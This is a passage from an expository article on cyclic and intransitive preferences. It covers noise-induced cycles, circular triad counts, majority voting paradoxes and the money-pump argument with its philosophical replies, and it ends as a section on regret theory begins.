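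The weaker conditions allow more kinds of behavior but make the probabilities harder to estimate from data. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that under the strong condition, the table can be estimated with an error that shrinks as the number of options grows, while the moderate and weak conditions do not permit meaningful estimation.

### Which kinds of noise guarantee which condition

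Thurstone's simple model and the Bradley–Terry model both assume that the errors are independent and follow the same distribution. The difference between two errors is therefore as likely to be positive as negative, so the option with the higher utility is chosen at least half the time. A larger utility margin never lowers its chance of being chosen. If A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, the margin of A over C is at least as large as that of A over B or B over C, so the strong condition holds.

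Now suppose jobs X and Y are at the same firm, with X paying slightly more, and job Z is in another city. The utility margins are 0.5 for X over Y, 0.5 for Y over Z, and 1 for X over Z. The person is unsure how much she would like the firm, but any mistake about it affects X and Y equally and cancels out when she compares them. The error in the margin is normal, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for X against Y and 2 for either of them against Z. She then picks X over Y with probability 0.84, Y over Z with probability 0.60, and X over Z with probability 0.69. These probabilities meet the moderate condition but not the strong one, even though all three come from one utility function.

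*Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) describes He and Natenzon's general model for such cases. The model divides each margin by a distance *d* between the two options before converting it to a probability, so that similar options are easier to compare. The distances must obey the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct distance from A to C is never longer than the route through B. He and Natenzon proved that a table of probabilities fits this model exactly when it meets the moderate condition.

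One direction has a short proof. Suppose that *u*(A) − *u*(B) is at least *m* times *d*(A, B), and *u*(B) − *u*(C) is at least *m* times *d*(B, C), where *m* is zero or more. Adding these, *u*(A) − *u*(C) is at least *m* times *d*(A, B) + *d*(B, C), and therefore at least *m* times *d*(A, C), because going through B can't be shorter than going directly. So the ratio for A and C is at least the smaller of the other two ratios, and the same holds for the probabilities. Jointly normal errors always fit this model, with the standard deviation of the error in each margin as the distance. Thurstone's general law therefore meets the moderate condition even when the errors are correlated or some options are harder to judge.

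Other errors can break even the weak condition. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, use a famous set of dice to show that independence is not enough. Suppose an agent perceives the utility of each option by rolling its die:

| Option | Faces of the die | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | 2.67 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
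| C | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.33 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

She picks A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over A, each with probability 2/3. A, B and C alone are enough to break the weak condition, because C also beats A with probability 5/9. The dice can be ranked consistently by their averages, but the errors are distributed so differently that the option with the higher average often loses.

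In economics, a random utility model is any model in which the agent picks the option with the highest randomly perceived utility. This includes the dice, models with any pattern of correlation between errors, and agents who switch at random between several complete rankings. (The next section explains how such a mixture can produce a majority cycle.) Some papers use the name only for models with independent, identically distributed errors. Stochastic transitivity is guaranteed only under this narrower definition.

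The broad class still rules out some tables. At most two of the three claims "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" can be true in any single ranking. So if the agent draws a ranking at random before each choice, the probabilities of the three choices sum to at most 2. For the dice, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 + 5/9, or about 1.89. Probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 would sum to 2.4, which no random mixture of rankings can produce.

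### How often noise alone produces a cycle

Suppose the person with four job offers compares each pair among B, C and D once. Under the Bradley–Terry model with independent errors in each comparison, she chooses B over C, C over D, and D over B with probability 0.622 × 0.622 × 0.269 = 0.104. The reverse cycle has probability 0.378 × 0.378 × 0.731 = 0.104. Her answers therefore form a cycle 21% of the time, even though they all come from one utility function.

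If the three offers are equally good, the chance of a cycle is 25%, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. When the researcher asks her about all four offers, her six answers contain at least one cycle 43% of the time. They match the order of her utilities on every pair 15% of the time.

The two directions of a cycle are equally likely under the Bradley–Terry model, because the odds around any loop multiply to 1. If someone's cycles nearly all ran in the same direction, that would be evidence against the model, even if there were few of them.

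These figures also depend on when the errors occur. If she forms one impression of each offer at the start of a session and keeps it, her answers never form a cycle within that session, although they may change by the next. The probabilities for each pair are the same as if she formed new impressions for every comparison, so a researcher who keeps only the totals cannot tell the two cases apart.

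When choices are noisy, a single cycle is only weak evidence that someone's preferences are inconsistent. A lack of cycles is also weak evidence of consistency, because random procedures for choosing among three options produce transitive answers fairly often, as Rubinstein and Segal (2012) show. So a small number of cycles doesn't prove that someone has fixed, transitive preferences and makes occasional mistakes.

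If the researcher asks about each pair nine times and takes the majority answer, the chance of a cycle among B, C and D falls from 21% to about 9%. With 25 answers per pair, it is below 2%. But if the three offers are equally good, the chance of a cycle stays at 25% for any odd number of answers, because each majority is equally likely to favor either offer.

Repetition is therefore not enough without a null model of how often cycles would appear if the agent were consistent apart from noise. For three options and independent answers, the moderate condition gives a simple one. Let *p* be the smaller of *P*(A, B) and *P*(B, C). The chance of a cycle is highest when *P*(A, C) equals *p*, the lowest value the condition allows. That chance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 25%. The weak condition allows up to 50%, which occurs when the agent always picks A over B and B over C, but picks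 A over C only half the time.

Suppose someone makes the same three comparisons in 100 separate rounds and gives a cycle in 40 of them. The moderate condition allows at most 25 on average, and 40 is more than three standard errors above that. A researcher can therefore reject the Bradley–Terry model, both versions of Thurstone's model and every other model that meets the moderate condition, but she cannot reject the weak condition. With 20 cycles, she could reject none of them. She also could not rule out coin tossing from that count alone, and would have to check whether the answers to each question consistently favor one option.

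This calculation assumes that the answers are independent. Someone who remembers choosing B over C may choose B again to seem consistent, so 25 answers may contain little more information than one. Regenwetter (2010) suggests separating the repetitions with decoys, which are unrelated questions that make earlier answers harder to remember.

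## How separately made comparisons come to contradict one another

Noise can produce a cycle even when an agent has a utility function. An agent who has no utility function and decides each pair of options separately can produce a cycle without any noise, even if she applies the same sensible rule to every pair.

### Most tables are not transitive

Suppose someone fills in a win-or-loss table by tossing a fair coin for each pair of options. With *n* options there are *m* = *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so there are 2ᵐ equally likely tables. Each transitive table corresponds to exactly one ranking, and *n* options have *n*! rankings (for four options, 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24). The chance that the table is transitive is therefore *n*!/2ᵐ.

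| Options | Possible tables | Transitive tables | Chance of a transitive table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |
| 10 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |

The chance falls quickly because every new option must be compared with all the old ones. Going from nine options to ten multiplies the number of rankings by 10 but the number of tables by 512.

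In *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026) say that the coin-toss model is often unrealistic because options usually differ in quality. They also discuss a model with a true ranking, in which each comparison independently agrees with the ranking with a fixed probability. Even if that probability is 0.9, the 45 comparisons among ten options are transitive only about 2.5% of the time.

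### Counting circular triads

In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed measuring how far a table of comparisons is from being transitive by counting its circular triads, which are cycles among three options. *Axiomatizations of inconsistency indices for triads* (2018) credits them with what was probably the first concept of inconsistency for pairwise comparisons.

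In a table without ties, longer cycles need no separate check, because each contains a circular triad. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a circular triad. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to three options. As Chatterjee and Bhattacharya note, a table without ties is therefore transitive exactly when it has no circular triads.

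Kendall and Babington Smith's formula gives the count without examining each triad. If *w* is the number of other options that an option beats, then

circular triads = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − the sum over all options of *w*(*w* − 1)/2.

The first term is the number of ways to choose three options. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (Kułakowski, 2017) explains the second. In a triad that is not circular, exactly one option beats the other two. An option with *w* wins beats both others in *w*(*w* − 1)/2 triads, one for each pair of options it beats. Subtracting these triads from the total leaves the circular ones.

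If coin tosses decide the comparisons, each triad has a 25% chance of being circular (see the previous section), so the average number of circular triads is *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/24. For ten options, the average is 30, the standard deviation is about 4.7, and the highest possible number is 40.

Suppose someone compares every pair among ten options and produces 12 circular triads. Her table is far from transitive, but the count is almost four standard deviations below the average for coin tosses. It is close to the average for someone who follows a true ranking and gets each comparison right 90% of the time, which is 120 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 10.8.

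### One altered entry

The person with four job offers created a contradiction by letting the commute decide between A and D, and recording that D beats A by 1. The win-or-loss version of her altered table is:

| Row against column | A | B | C | D | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **B** | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| **D** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

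Four options form four triads. A triad is non-circular when one option beats the other two. A and B have two wins each, so each accounts for one non-circular triad. C and D have only one win each, so they account for none. The remaining two triads are circular. One is the cycle among A, B and D from the first section. In the other, A beats C, C beats D, and D beats A.

Four options can have at most two circular triads when there are no ties. Kendall and Babington Smith also defined a coefficient of consistency, which is 1 minus the ratio of the actual number of circular triads to the highest possible number. Altering one entry lowered the table's coefficient from 1, perfect consistency, to 0, the lowest possible score, even though changing that entry back would restore the ranking. (A later section discusses how to repair a table when nobody knows which entry is wrong.) Slater (1961), in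 *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, notes that Kendall and Babington Smith gave only simplicity and convenience as reasons for counting triads.

The number of circular triads created by reversing one comparison depends on how far apart the two options are in the ranking. Suppose X is *k* places above Y, and only the comparison between them is reversed, so that Y beats X. Each option Z between them then forms a circular triad with X and Y, because X beats Z, Z beats Y, and Y beats X. An option ranked above both still beats both, and an option ranked below both still loses to both, so neither forms a circular triad with X and Y. The reversal therefore creates exactly *k* − 1 circular triads, one for each option between X and Y. A and D are three places apart, so reversing their comparison creates two. With ten options, reversing the comparison between the best and the worst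 creates eight.

When X and Y are neighbors in the ranking, *k* is 1 and the reversal creates no circular triads, because the two options just swap places. If someone with ten options reverses one of the 45 comparisons at random, she creates 8/3 circular triads on average, but she creates none if the comparison is one of the nine between neighbors. Real slips are probably even harder to detect, because people are most likely to confuse options they value almost equally, and those tend to be neighbors.

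### Ignoring small differences

An agent doesn't need to make a slip to get a cycle. Suppose someone cares most about salary, but thinks it petty to fuss over less than $2,000 a year. If two salaries differ by less than that, she takes the job with the shorter commute. She has three offers:

| Job | Salary | Commute |
|---|---|---|
| P | $60,000 | 10 minutes |
| Q | $61,500 | 25 minutes |
| R | $63,000 | 40 minutes |

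P and Q differ by $1,500, so she ignores the money and prefers P to Q. For the same reason, she prefers Q to R. But P and R differ by $3,000, which is too much for her to ignore, so she prefers R to P. The section on measured preferences describes a well-known experiment that the psychologist Amos Tversky built around choices like these.

A fixed exchange rate between money and time would prevent the cycle. Each step from P to Q to R adds $1,500 of salary and 15 minutes of commuting, or $100 for each extra minute. If she values a minute at less than $100, she prefers R to Q and Q to P; if she values it at more, she prefers P to Q and Q to R. Either way, her choice between P and R follows from the other two.

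A wider threshold still produces contradictions once the list is long enough. Suppose the list continues in the same steps to a fifth job that pays $66,000, and she ignores differences below $5,000. Only the first and last jobs differ by enough for salary to decide. Every other comparison follows the commute, so her table matches a ranking by commute except for that one pair, which forms a circular triad with each of the three jobs in between.

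The cycle also requires a second attribute. If she cared only about salary and could not distinguish salaries less than $2,000 apart, she would be indifferent between P and Q and between Q and R, but prefer R to P. Her preferences would not be transitive, but her strict preferences could never form a cycle, because each would favor the higher salary.

Kendall and Babington Smith's count does not cover ties like these. Kułakowski shows that ties allow more inconsistency. With four options, all four triads can be inconsistent, compared with at most two when there are no ties. For example, this happens if someone prefers A to B and C to D but is indifferent between every other pair, because each triad then contains two ties and one strict preference.

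The salary threshold lets one consideration decide some pairs and another decide the rest. Written rules can have the same effect. Klimenko (2015), in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, imagines a safety regulation for the manager of an industrial site where a fire has started. She can evacuate, monitor the fire from a safe place, or organize the staff to fight it. The regulation has three instructions:

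- Staff must stay on site if there is no immediate danger, so monitoring comes before evacuating.
- The manager must lead the staff in containing the emergency where necessary, so fighting the fire comes before monitoring it.
- The manager must evacuate the staff whenever they are in significant danger, so evacuating comes before fighting the fire.

Each instruction sounds reasonable, and whoever drafted the regulation may never have compared all three actions at once.

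### Choosing whatever is more likely to do better

In the next example, the agent uses the same criterion for every pair and ignores nothing small. Carpitella, Kratochvíl and Pištěk (2024), in *Multi-criteria decision making beyond consistency*, describe a fund manager who chooses between independent assets by asking which is more likely to give the higher return. The assets are:

| Asset | Possible returns | Average return |
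|---|---|---|
| D | 9% with probability 1/3, otherwise 0% | 3% |
| E | −1% with probability 1/3, otherwise 5% | 3% |
| F | 3% for certain | 3% |

Asset D beats E whenever D returns 9%, which has probability 1/3. It also beats E when D returns 0% and E returns −1%, which has probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. D therefore beats E with probability 5/9, so she prefers D to E. She prefers E to F because E returns 5% with probability 2/3, and F to D because D returns 0% with probability 2/3. Her preferences form a cycle, although she knows all the probabilities and calculates correctly.

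The arithmetic resembles that of the dice in the previous section, but the randomness has a different source. The dice stood for errors in an agent's perception, so her choices varied from one occasion to the next. The fund manager makes no such errors and gives the same three answers every time.

Under her rule, it matters which asset does better but not by how much. If D's good return rose from 9% to 90%, its average return would rise to 30%, but none of the three probabilities would change, so she would still prefer a guaranteed 3% to asset D. The equal averages in the original example therefore do not cause the cycle.

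The chance that one asset beats another depends on both assets, so the manager cannot record it as a score for D alone. She could avoid the cycle by giving each possible return a utility and ranking the assets by their average utility, because each asset would then have a single number. Carpitella and colleagues argue that such a cycle need not be a flaw in the manager's answers, and propose a decision method that accepts it as valid input. The next section covers whether preferences like these can be rational.

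### Majority voting

A group can have cyclic preferences even if every member's preferences are transitive. Suppose three voters rank three candidates as follows:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer X to Y, voters 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, and voters 2 and 3 prefer Z to X. The group therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Voting by pairwise comparison is much older, and Kułakowski traces it to Ramon Llull in the thirteenth century.

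Larger groups can produce cycles with larger majorities. For example, ten voters might rank ten candidates in the same circular order, with each voter starting one place further along than the previous voter. Nine of the ten voters would then prefer the first candidate to the second, nine would prefer the second to the third, and so on, until nine preferred the tenth to the first.

Majority voting doesn't often produce cycles if voters choose their rankings at random. With three voters and three candidates, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings, and 12 of them (5.6%) give a cycle. As the number of voters grows, the figure approaches 8.8%. Both are well below the 25% for comparisons decided by coin tosses, because each voter's own answers are transitive, which limits how the majorities can combine.

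David McGarvey proved in 1953, however, that any win-or-loss table without ties is the majority table of some group of voters who each have a transitive ranking. One such group has two voters for each pair of options. If X beats Y in the table, one voter ranks X first, Y second, and the rest in any order. The other ranks the rest in the opposite order, followed by X and then Y. Both prefer X to Y, and they cancel each other out on every other pair. The altered job-offer table has six pairs, so this group would have 12 voters. A cycle in a group's preferences is therefore no evidence that any member of the group is inconsistent.

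The "voters" can also be criteria in one person's mind. Suppose someone rates three jobs from 0 to 10 on three criteria and prefers whichever job is ahead on at least two of them:

| Job | Pay | Location | Interest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 9 | 2 | 6 | 17 |
| L | 5 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| M | 4 | 3 | 7 | 14 |

K beats L on pay and interest, L beats M on pay and location, and M beats K on location and interest. Preferring whichever option wins on more criteria therefore produces a cycle, even though the nine ratings are consistent. M beats K by only one point each on location and interest and trails by five on pay, but the rule gives all three differences equal weight.

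If she adds up the ratings instead, K comes first, L second and M third. The totals are a utility function, so they cannot produce a cycle. Klimenko notes that adding ratings requires criteria with a common unit of satisfaction, so that a point for pay is worth a known number of points for location. Counting criteria requires no common unit, which may be why people find it attractive.

Majority rule can also produce tables that a random mixture of rankings cannot. Suppose one of the three voters above is drawn at random to decide each pair. X then beats Y with probability 2/3, Y beats Z with probability 2/3, and Z beats X with probability 2/3. These probabilities sum to 2, the highest total a mixture of rankings allows. When all three voters decide by majority, each result is certain and the total is 3. In a model by Makhijani and Ugander, each option has a noisy score on each of several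 attributes, and the option ahead on most attributes wins. They show that three attributes are enough to reproduce any set of choice probabilities for three options.

### Answers that depend on order or wording

In a genuine cycle, the agent has one settled answer for each pair, and the contradiction appears only when three answers are combined. But a person may also give different answers about a single pair, preferring A when an interviewer asks "A or B?" and B when asked "B or A?". The table then fails the mirror condition, and it is too early to check it for cycles.

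*Some problems in paired comparisons and goodness of fit for logistic regression* reviews versions of the Bradley–Terry model that allow for the effect of presentation order. A simple version adds a constant to the margin of whichever option comes first. Suppose someone values A, B and C equally, and the constant is 1. She then picks the first option with probability 0.731 in every question. If a researcher puts "A first" in cell (A, B) and "B first" in cell (B, A), both entries are 0.731, and they sum to 1.46 instead of 1.

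If the researcher asks about each pair in only one order, the problem is harder to see. When the questions are "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?", the chance that the answers form a cycle is 41%, compared with 25% if order had no effect. If the last question is "A or C?" instead, the chance falls to 20%. The same habit can create cycles or hide them, depending on which option each question names first.

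A researcher can distinguish a genuine cycle from a bias toward the first option by asking every question with the options in both orders. A person with a genuine cycle will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A in either order. If she merely favors the first option, the cycle will tend to change direction when the researcher reverses the order.

The effect of wording is harder to remove than the effect of order. A person may prefer one job when a recruiter says that 90% of its new employees stay for a year, and the other job when the recruiter says that 10% leave within a year. A researcher can present a pair in both orders and average the results, but there is no complete list of wordings to average over, and no obvious way to decide which one is neutral.

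### Answers that depend on what else is on offer

A table can also be well formed and transitive but fail to describe the agent if her choice between two options depends on which others are available. Suppose a diner always orders the second-cheapest wine. Given any two bottles, she takes the more expensive one, so her pairwise choices rank a $30 bottle above a $20 one and a $20 bottle above a $10 one. When all three are available, she orders the $20 bottle, although the table ranks the $30 bottle first.

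Checking for circular triads cannot reveal this fault, because the pairwise table contains none. A researcher would have to observe choices from larger menus. Ten options form 45 pairs but 1,013 menus of two or more options. With a utility function, ten numbers determine the choice from every menu, because the agent takes the available option with the highest utility.

An agent with cyclic preferences needs another rule to choose from all the options in the cycle, and that rule can make her choice between two options depend on which others are available. Klimenko suggests scoring each option by its average margin over the options present, counting its margin over itself as 0. In the fire example, he sets the margins at 1 for monitoring over evacuating, 0.5 for fighting the fire over monitoring it, and 2 for evacuating over fighting it. With all three actions available, evacuating scores 1/3,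 monitoring scores 1/6, and fighting the fire scores −1/2, so the manager should evacuate. If she can only monitor or evacuate, she should monitor.

The size of this effect depends on the sum of the margins around the loop. For three options,

A's average − B's average = *d*(A, B) + (*d*(A, C) + *d*(C, B) + *d*(B, A))/3.

If A is evacuating, B is monitoring and C is fighting the fire, this is −1 + (2 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 1/6, so adding C reverses the preference between A and B. If the margins come from one utility function, the sum in brackets is zero, and adding C does not change the comparison between A and B.

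Klimenko argues that the manager's change of mind is not a fallacy, because she can infer something about how dangerous the fire is from the option of fighting it. On this view, monitoring a fire that staff may have to fight is a different option from monitoring a harmless one, and a table that listed them separately would show no menu dependence. The same argument would defend the diner's choice if she learned something about the bottles from a longer wine list. But if every change of menu created new options, no pattern of choices could count as inconsistent, so anyone who defends a choice this way has to say what the chooser learned from the extra option.

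## The money-pump argument against cyclic preferences

Several rules in the previous section looked sensible but still produced cycles, so it isn't obvious that someone with cyclic preferences is making a mistake. In the best-known argument that she is making one, a trader exploits her preferences until she has paid for something she already had.

### Three trades

Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, retells the first example of this kind, which Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955. Mr. S. can have one of three university posts:

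| Post | Rank | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

He prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank matters more to him than $500. But he prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up.

Suppose he holds the contract for A. The head of department offers to swap it for C if he pays a penny. He prefers C, so he pays. She then offers B in exchange for C and another penny, and he pays again. Finally, she offers A in exchange for B and a third penny. He accepts, which leaves him with his original contract and three pennies less. She can repeat the three swaps, and a hundred rounds would cost him $3.

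Nobody could money-pump a person who acts on a fixed utility function. She accepts a trade only if it raises her utility after the payment, so accepting all three trades would leave her with more utility than she started with. But the trades would leave her with A minus three pennies, which has less utility than A, so she would refuse at least one of them.

### The premises

The story about Mr. S. needs some general premises to become an argument. The list below simplifies the premises that Gustafsson (2022) uses in *Money-Pump Arguments* to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational.

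1. At each step, the agent chooses what he prefers.
2. If he prefers one option to another, some payment is small enough that he would still prefer the first option after paying it.
3. He knows the whole series of offers in advance.
4. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
5. If certain preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

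The second premise rules out an agent who avoids the money pump by never paying for anything. The payment can be anything the agent would rather keep, including money. If the agent finds even a penny too much, the exploiter can ask it to accept a small chance of having to pay one instead.

The third premise is needed because a person who loses money to a better-informed trader may just be badly informed. But once Mr. S. knows which trades he will be offered, the three trades no longer work.

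### Looking ahead

Mr. S. might notice that the three trades together would only leave him three pennies poorer, and refuse the first. A more careful method is backward induction, in which he predicts his last choice first and works back to the present.

At the third trade, he would pay to swap B for A. Giving up C at the second trade would therefore leave him with A, at a total cost of three pennies. He would rather keep C, for which he has paid only one penny, so he would refuse. The first trade therefore lets him get C for a penny and keep it. He accepts that trade and refuses the second, because he prefers having C, even after paying a penny, to the post he started with, A.

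Wlodek Rabinowicz found a way around this in 2000. In his version, the exploiter repeats any offer the agent refuses, up to a total of three offers, and backward induction then leads the agent to accept all three. However, the calculation depends on the agent trusting himself to choose rationally even after an irrational choice, when he might reasonably expect to make another mistake.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) removes this weakness by having the head of department ask for the payment first. Mr. S. again starts with A, and he knows about all three offers in advance. Accepting any of them ends the trading.

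| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | He keeps A and pays a penny | He gets the second offer |
| Second | He swaps A for B, free of charge | He gets the third offer |
| Third | He swaps A for C, free of charge | He keeps A, free of charge |

He could keep A for nothing by refusing three times. But he reasons as follows:

- At the third offer, he would take C, because he prefers C to A.
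- At the second offer, refusing would therefore get him C. He prefers B to C, so he would take B.
- At the first offer, refusing would therefore get him B. He prefers A to B even if A costs a penny, so he pays.

Here Mr. S. never has to assume that he will stay rational after making a mistake, because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the trading. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show this by contradiction. Suppose it were rational to refuse the first two offers. Mr. S. would reach the third offer still rational and take C. Knowing this, he should have taken B at the second offer, so refusing it was irrational. Now suppose it were rational to refuse only the first offer. He would then take B at the second. Knowing this, he should have paid the penny, so refusing the first offer is irrational too.

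The same design works for longer cycles, with one offer for each option. It can also cost Mr. S. far more than a penny. Suppose he would always pay one cent more for the better of two neighboring posts in his cycle, however much he was already paying. The last offer is now C for one cent. The offer before it is B for two cents, the one before that is A for three cents, and so on back to a first offer of A for $1,000,000.02. He prefers each offer to the next one even though it costs one cent more, so he accepts the first and pays over a million dollars for a contract he already has.

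### What the new version assumes

To show that an agent who looks ahead can be exploited, Gustafsson has to replace the first premise with two stronger ones. One is that the agent predicts his own later choices and acts on those predictions, at least as long as he has done nothing irrational. The other, which Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, is that what it is rational for the agent to choose depends only on what he can still get, not on offers he has already refused. Gustafsson also assumes that the series of offers is possible for the options in question.

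Given his preferences, Mr. S. does nothing wrong when he pays the penny, because he correctly predicts that he would otherwise end up with B. Gustafsson accepts this and directs the argument at the preferences themselves, since the cycle is the only reason Mr. S. cannot count on himself to refuse all three offers. The argument then depends on what "could have kept for free" means in the fourth premise. Mr. S. could have kept A in the sense that nobody would have stopped him from refusing three times. But a critic who thinks an outcome is available only if the agent can rely on himself to reach it will say that A was never available for free, and that Mr. S. broke no rule by paying.

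The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed that an agent with cyclic preferences could regulate himself by avoiding, where he can, any choice that might lead to something he would not have picked from the full list of outcomes. Mr. S. would never pick "A minus a penny" from a list that includes A, so he refuses the first offer. Gustafsson answers that the proof by contradiction still applies to such an agent, and also designs a pump that works despite the rule. Suppose a draw with three equally likely results will decide which post Mr. S. gets, and he can pay one cent before the draw to prevent any further trading. If he does not pay, he can pay two cents after the draw to swap the post he won for the one he prefers to it.

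| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draw without any trades | A | B | C |
| Pay before the draw | A minus 1¢ | B minus 1¢ | C minus 1¢ |
| Swap after the draw | C minus 2¢ | A minus 2¢ | B minus 2¢ |

He knows that he would accept the swap after any result, so he has a one-third chance of each post whatever he does, and pays either one cent or two. Ahmed's rule doesn't help. Mr. S. would pick the draw without any trades over both outcomes, but he can't rely on himself to refuse the swap, so he pays one cent in advance.

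Some critics say the argument would also show ordinary preferences to be irrational, because an infinite series of offers can exploit people who have them. Suppose each offer adds some money, but anyone who accepts every offer must return all of it and pay a little extra. A person who prefers more money seems bound to accept each time. Gustafsson replies that foresight protects her. If it were rational to accept every later offer, accepting the first would lead to a loss, so it can't be rational to accept them all. Foresight doesn't protect Mr. S., because it leads him to pay.

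### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended what he called resolute choice. A resolute Mr. S. decides at the start to refuse all three offers and then does so, so he keeps A and pays nothing.

The difficulty comes at the third offer, when he can have C for free and prefers it to A. Gustafsson considers the possible reasons for refusing. If adopting the plan has changed his preferences so that he now prefers A to C, he has escaped the pump by giving up the cycle, as the argument recommends. If adopting the plan has made him unable to accept, he had an extra option at the start, which was to bind himself, like Odysseus having himself tied to the mast. The original problem doesn't include that option, and the exploiter could make it too expensive to use.

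The remaining possibility is that Mr. S. still prefers C, is able to take it, and refuses because of his plan. Gustafsson considers this irrational, since Mr. S.'s preferences are supposed to include everything he cares about. A defender of resolute choice can answer that the plan leaves Mr. S. better off than he would have been without it. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but not to follow it at the third offer, where the alternative to A is C.

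This reply depends on Decision-Tree Separability, which McClennen rejects, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks a past decision can itself be a reason to act. Against such a person, the pump shows only that cyclic preferences must be combined with resolute choice. An agent with a utility function doesn't need resolve here, because at every offer his preferences agree with the plan he made at the start.

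### The absence of real exploiters

Few people will meet a trader who knows their preferences and arranges a series of offers around them. Levy quotes the philosopher David Lewis on a similar argument about betting, in which a bookmaker (a "Dutch bookie") offers a set of bets that guarantees the bettor a loss. Lewis admits that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around", and that one can refuse to deal with them. He thinks the sure loss matters because it reveals that the bettor holds two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, which is irrational whether or not it is risky.

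Defenders of the money pump take the same view of cyclic preferences. Gustafsson relies on the fifth premise, which he supports by saying there is no "rational luck", meaning that whether a person is rational shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet. He does not claim that people with cyclic preferences usually come to harm.

If the exploiter only exposes a fault, we should be able to describe the fault without mentioning the exploiter. Gustafsson tried to do this in 2013 by giving Mr. S. a single choice among all three posts. Whichever post he takes, he prefers another. Levy objects that this assumes his preferences between pairs also determine what he wants when he chooses among three. Mr. S. could draw lots, or decide in some other way, and be content with the result. As the previous section explained, an agent with cyclic preferences needs another rule for choosing among three or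 more options anyway, and needing one doesn't prove that he is irrational.

The comparison with Lewis's bettor is also imperfect. The bettor values one transaction in two ways, whereas Mr. S. has one settled answer to each of three questions. His answers conflict only if a preference has to reflect how much value each post has on its own. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave this issue open, and say that they do not discuss whether being exploitable shows that cyclic preferences are irrational.

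### Describing the options more finely

Levy discusses a case from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. He explains that staying at home would be cowardly if he had turned down mountaineering, but not if he had turned down Rome. Staying at home after turning down mountaineering is then a different option from staying at home after turning down Rome. Each appears in only one of his comparisons, so the cycle disappears.

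Mr. S. can try the same defense against the money pump. He says he prefers A minus a penny to B, but prefers B to "A minus a penny when I could have had A for free". He then refuses the first offer and ends up with B.

The defense always succeeds if anyone may divide options in this way without limit. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (Baumann 2022) rewrites every preference for A over B as a preference for "A when compared with B" over "B when compared with A". Three options become six, and no two comparisons share an option. Preferences can then never be intransitive, but they are transitive only trivially, because preferring A to B and B to C implies nothing about A and C.

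The same redescription makes a utility function useless as a test of consistency. Ten options become 90, because each is described separately for each of the nine alternatives it is compared with, and each of the 45 comparisons involves two that appear in no other comparison. Assigning the winner of each comparison a utility of 1 and the loser a utility of 0 therefore gives a utility function for every win-or-loss table, however many cycles the table contains under the original descriptions.

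Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the general point in 2018 using utilities for entire histories of the world. For any agent, a utility function can assign 1 to every history in which the agent acts exactly as it does in reality, and 0 to all others. Any behavior then maximizes utility, even if the agent is a robot that only twitches.

Broome therefore proposed counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's outcomes pass this test if it is reasonable for him to mind being a coward. But if two outcomes differ only in which other option was available, and that gives no reason to prefer one to the other, they count as the same outcome and the cycle remains.

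Gustafsson uses a similar limit and argues that Mr. S. violates it. He thinks it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having been money pumped. At the first offer, Mr. S. already knows he won't keep A for free, so he should treat that possibility as lost, as a sensible investor ignores money she can't recover.

The limit allows the rule against cycles to exclude some preferences, but it also means nobody can find a contradiction just by inspecting a table. Someone must first decide what a person may reasonably care about, which Gustafsson acknowledges goes beyond a purely formal theory. A person who thinks it reasonable to resent paying for what she could have had for free can reject his verdict. But she can't use the finer description to show that cyclic preferences are rational, because her preferences contain no cycle under that description.

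### Regret theory

The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a theory in 1982 in which some cyclic preferences are reasonable. They suggested that a person choosing between two gambles considers how she will feel when she learns what the gamble she turned down would have paid. She compares the two payoffs for each possible result, and doubling the difference between them more than doubles its weight in her choice.

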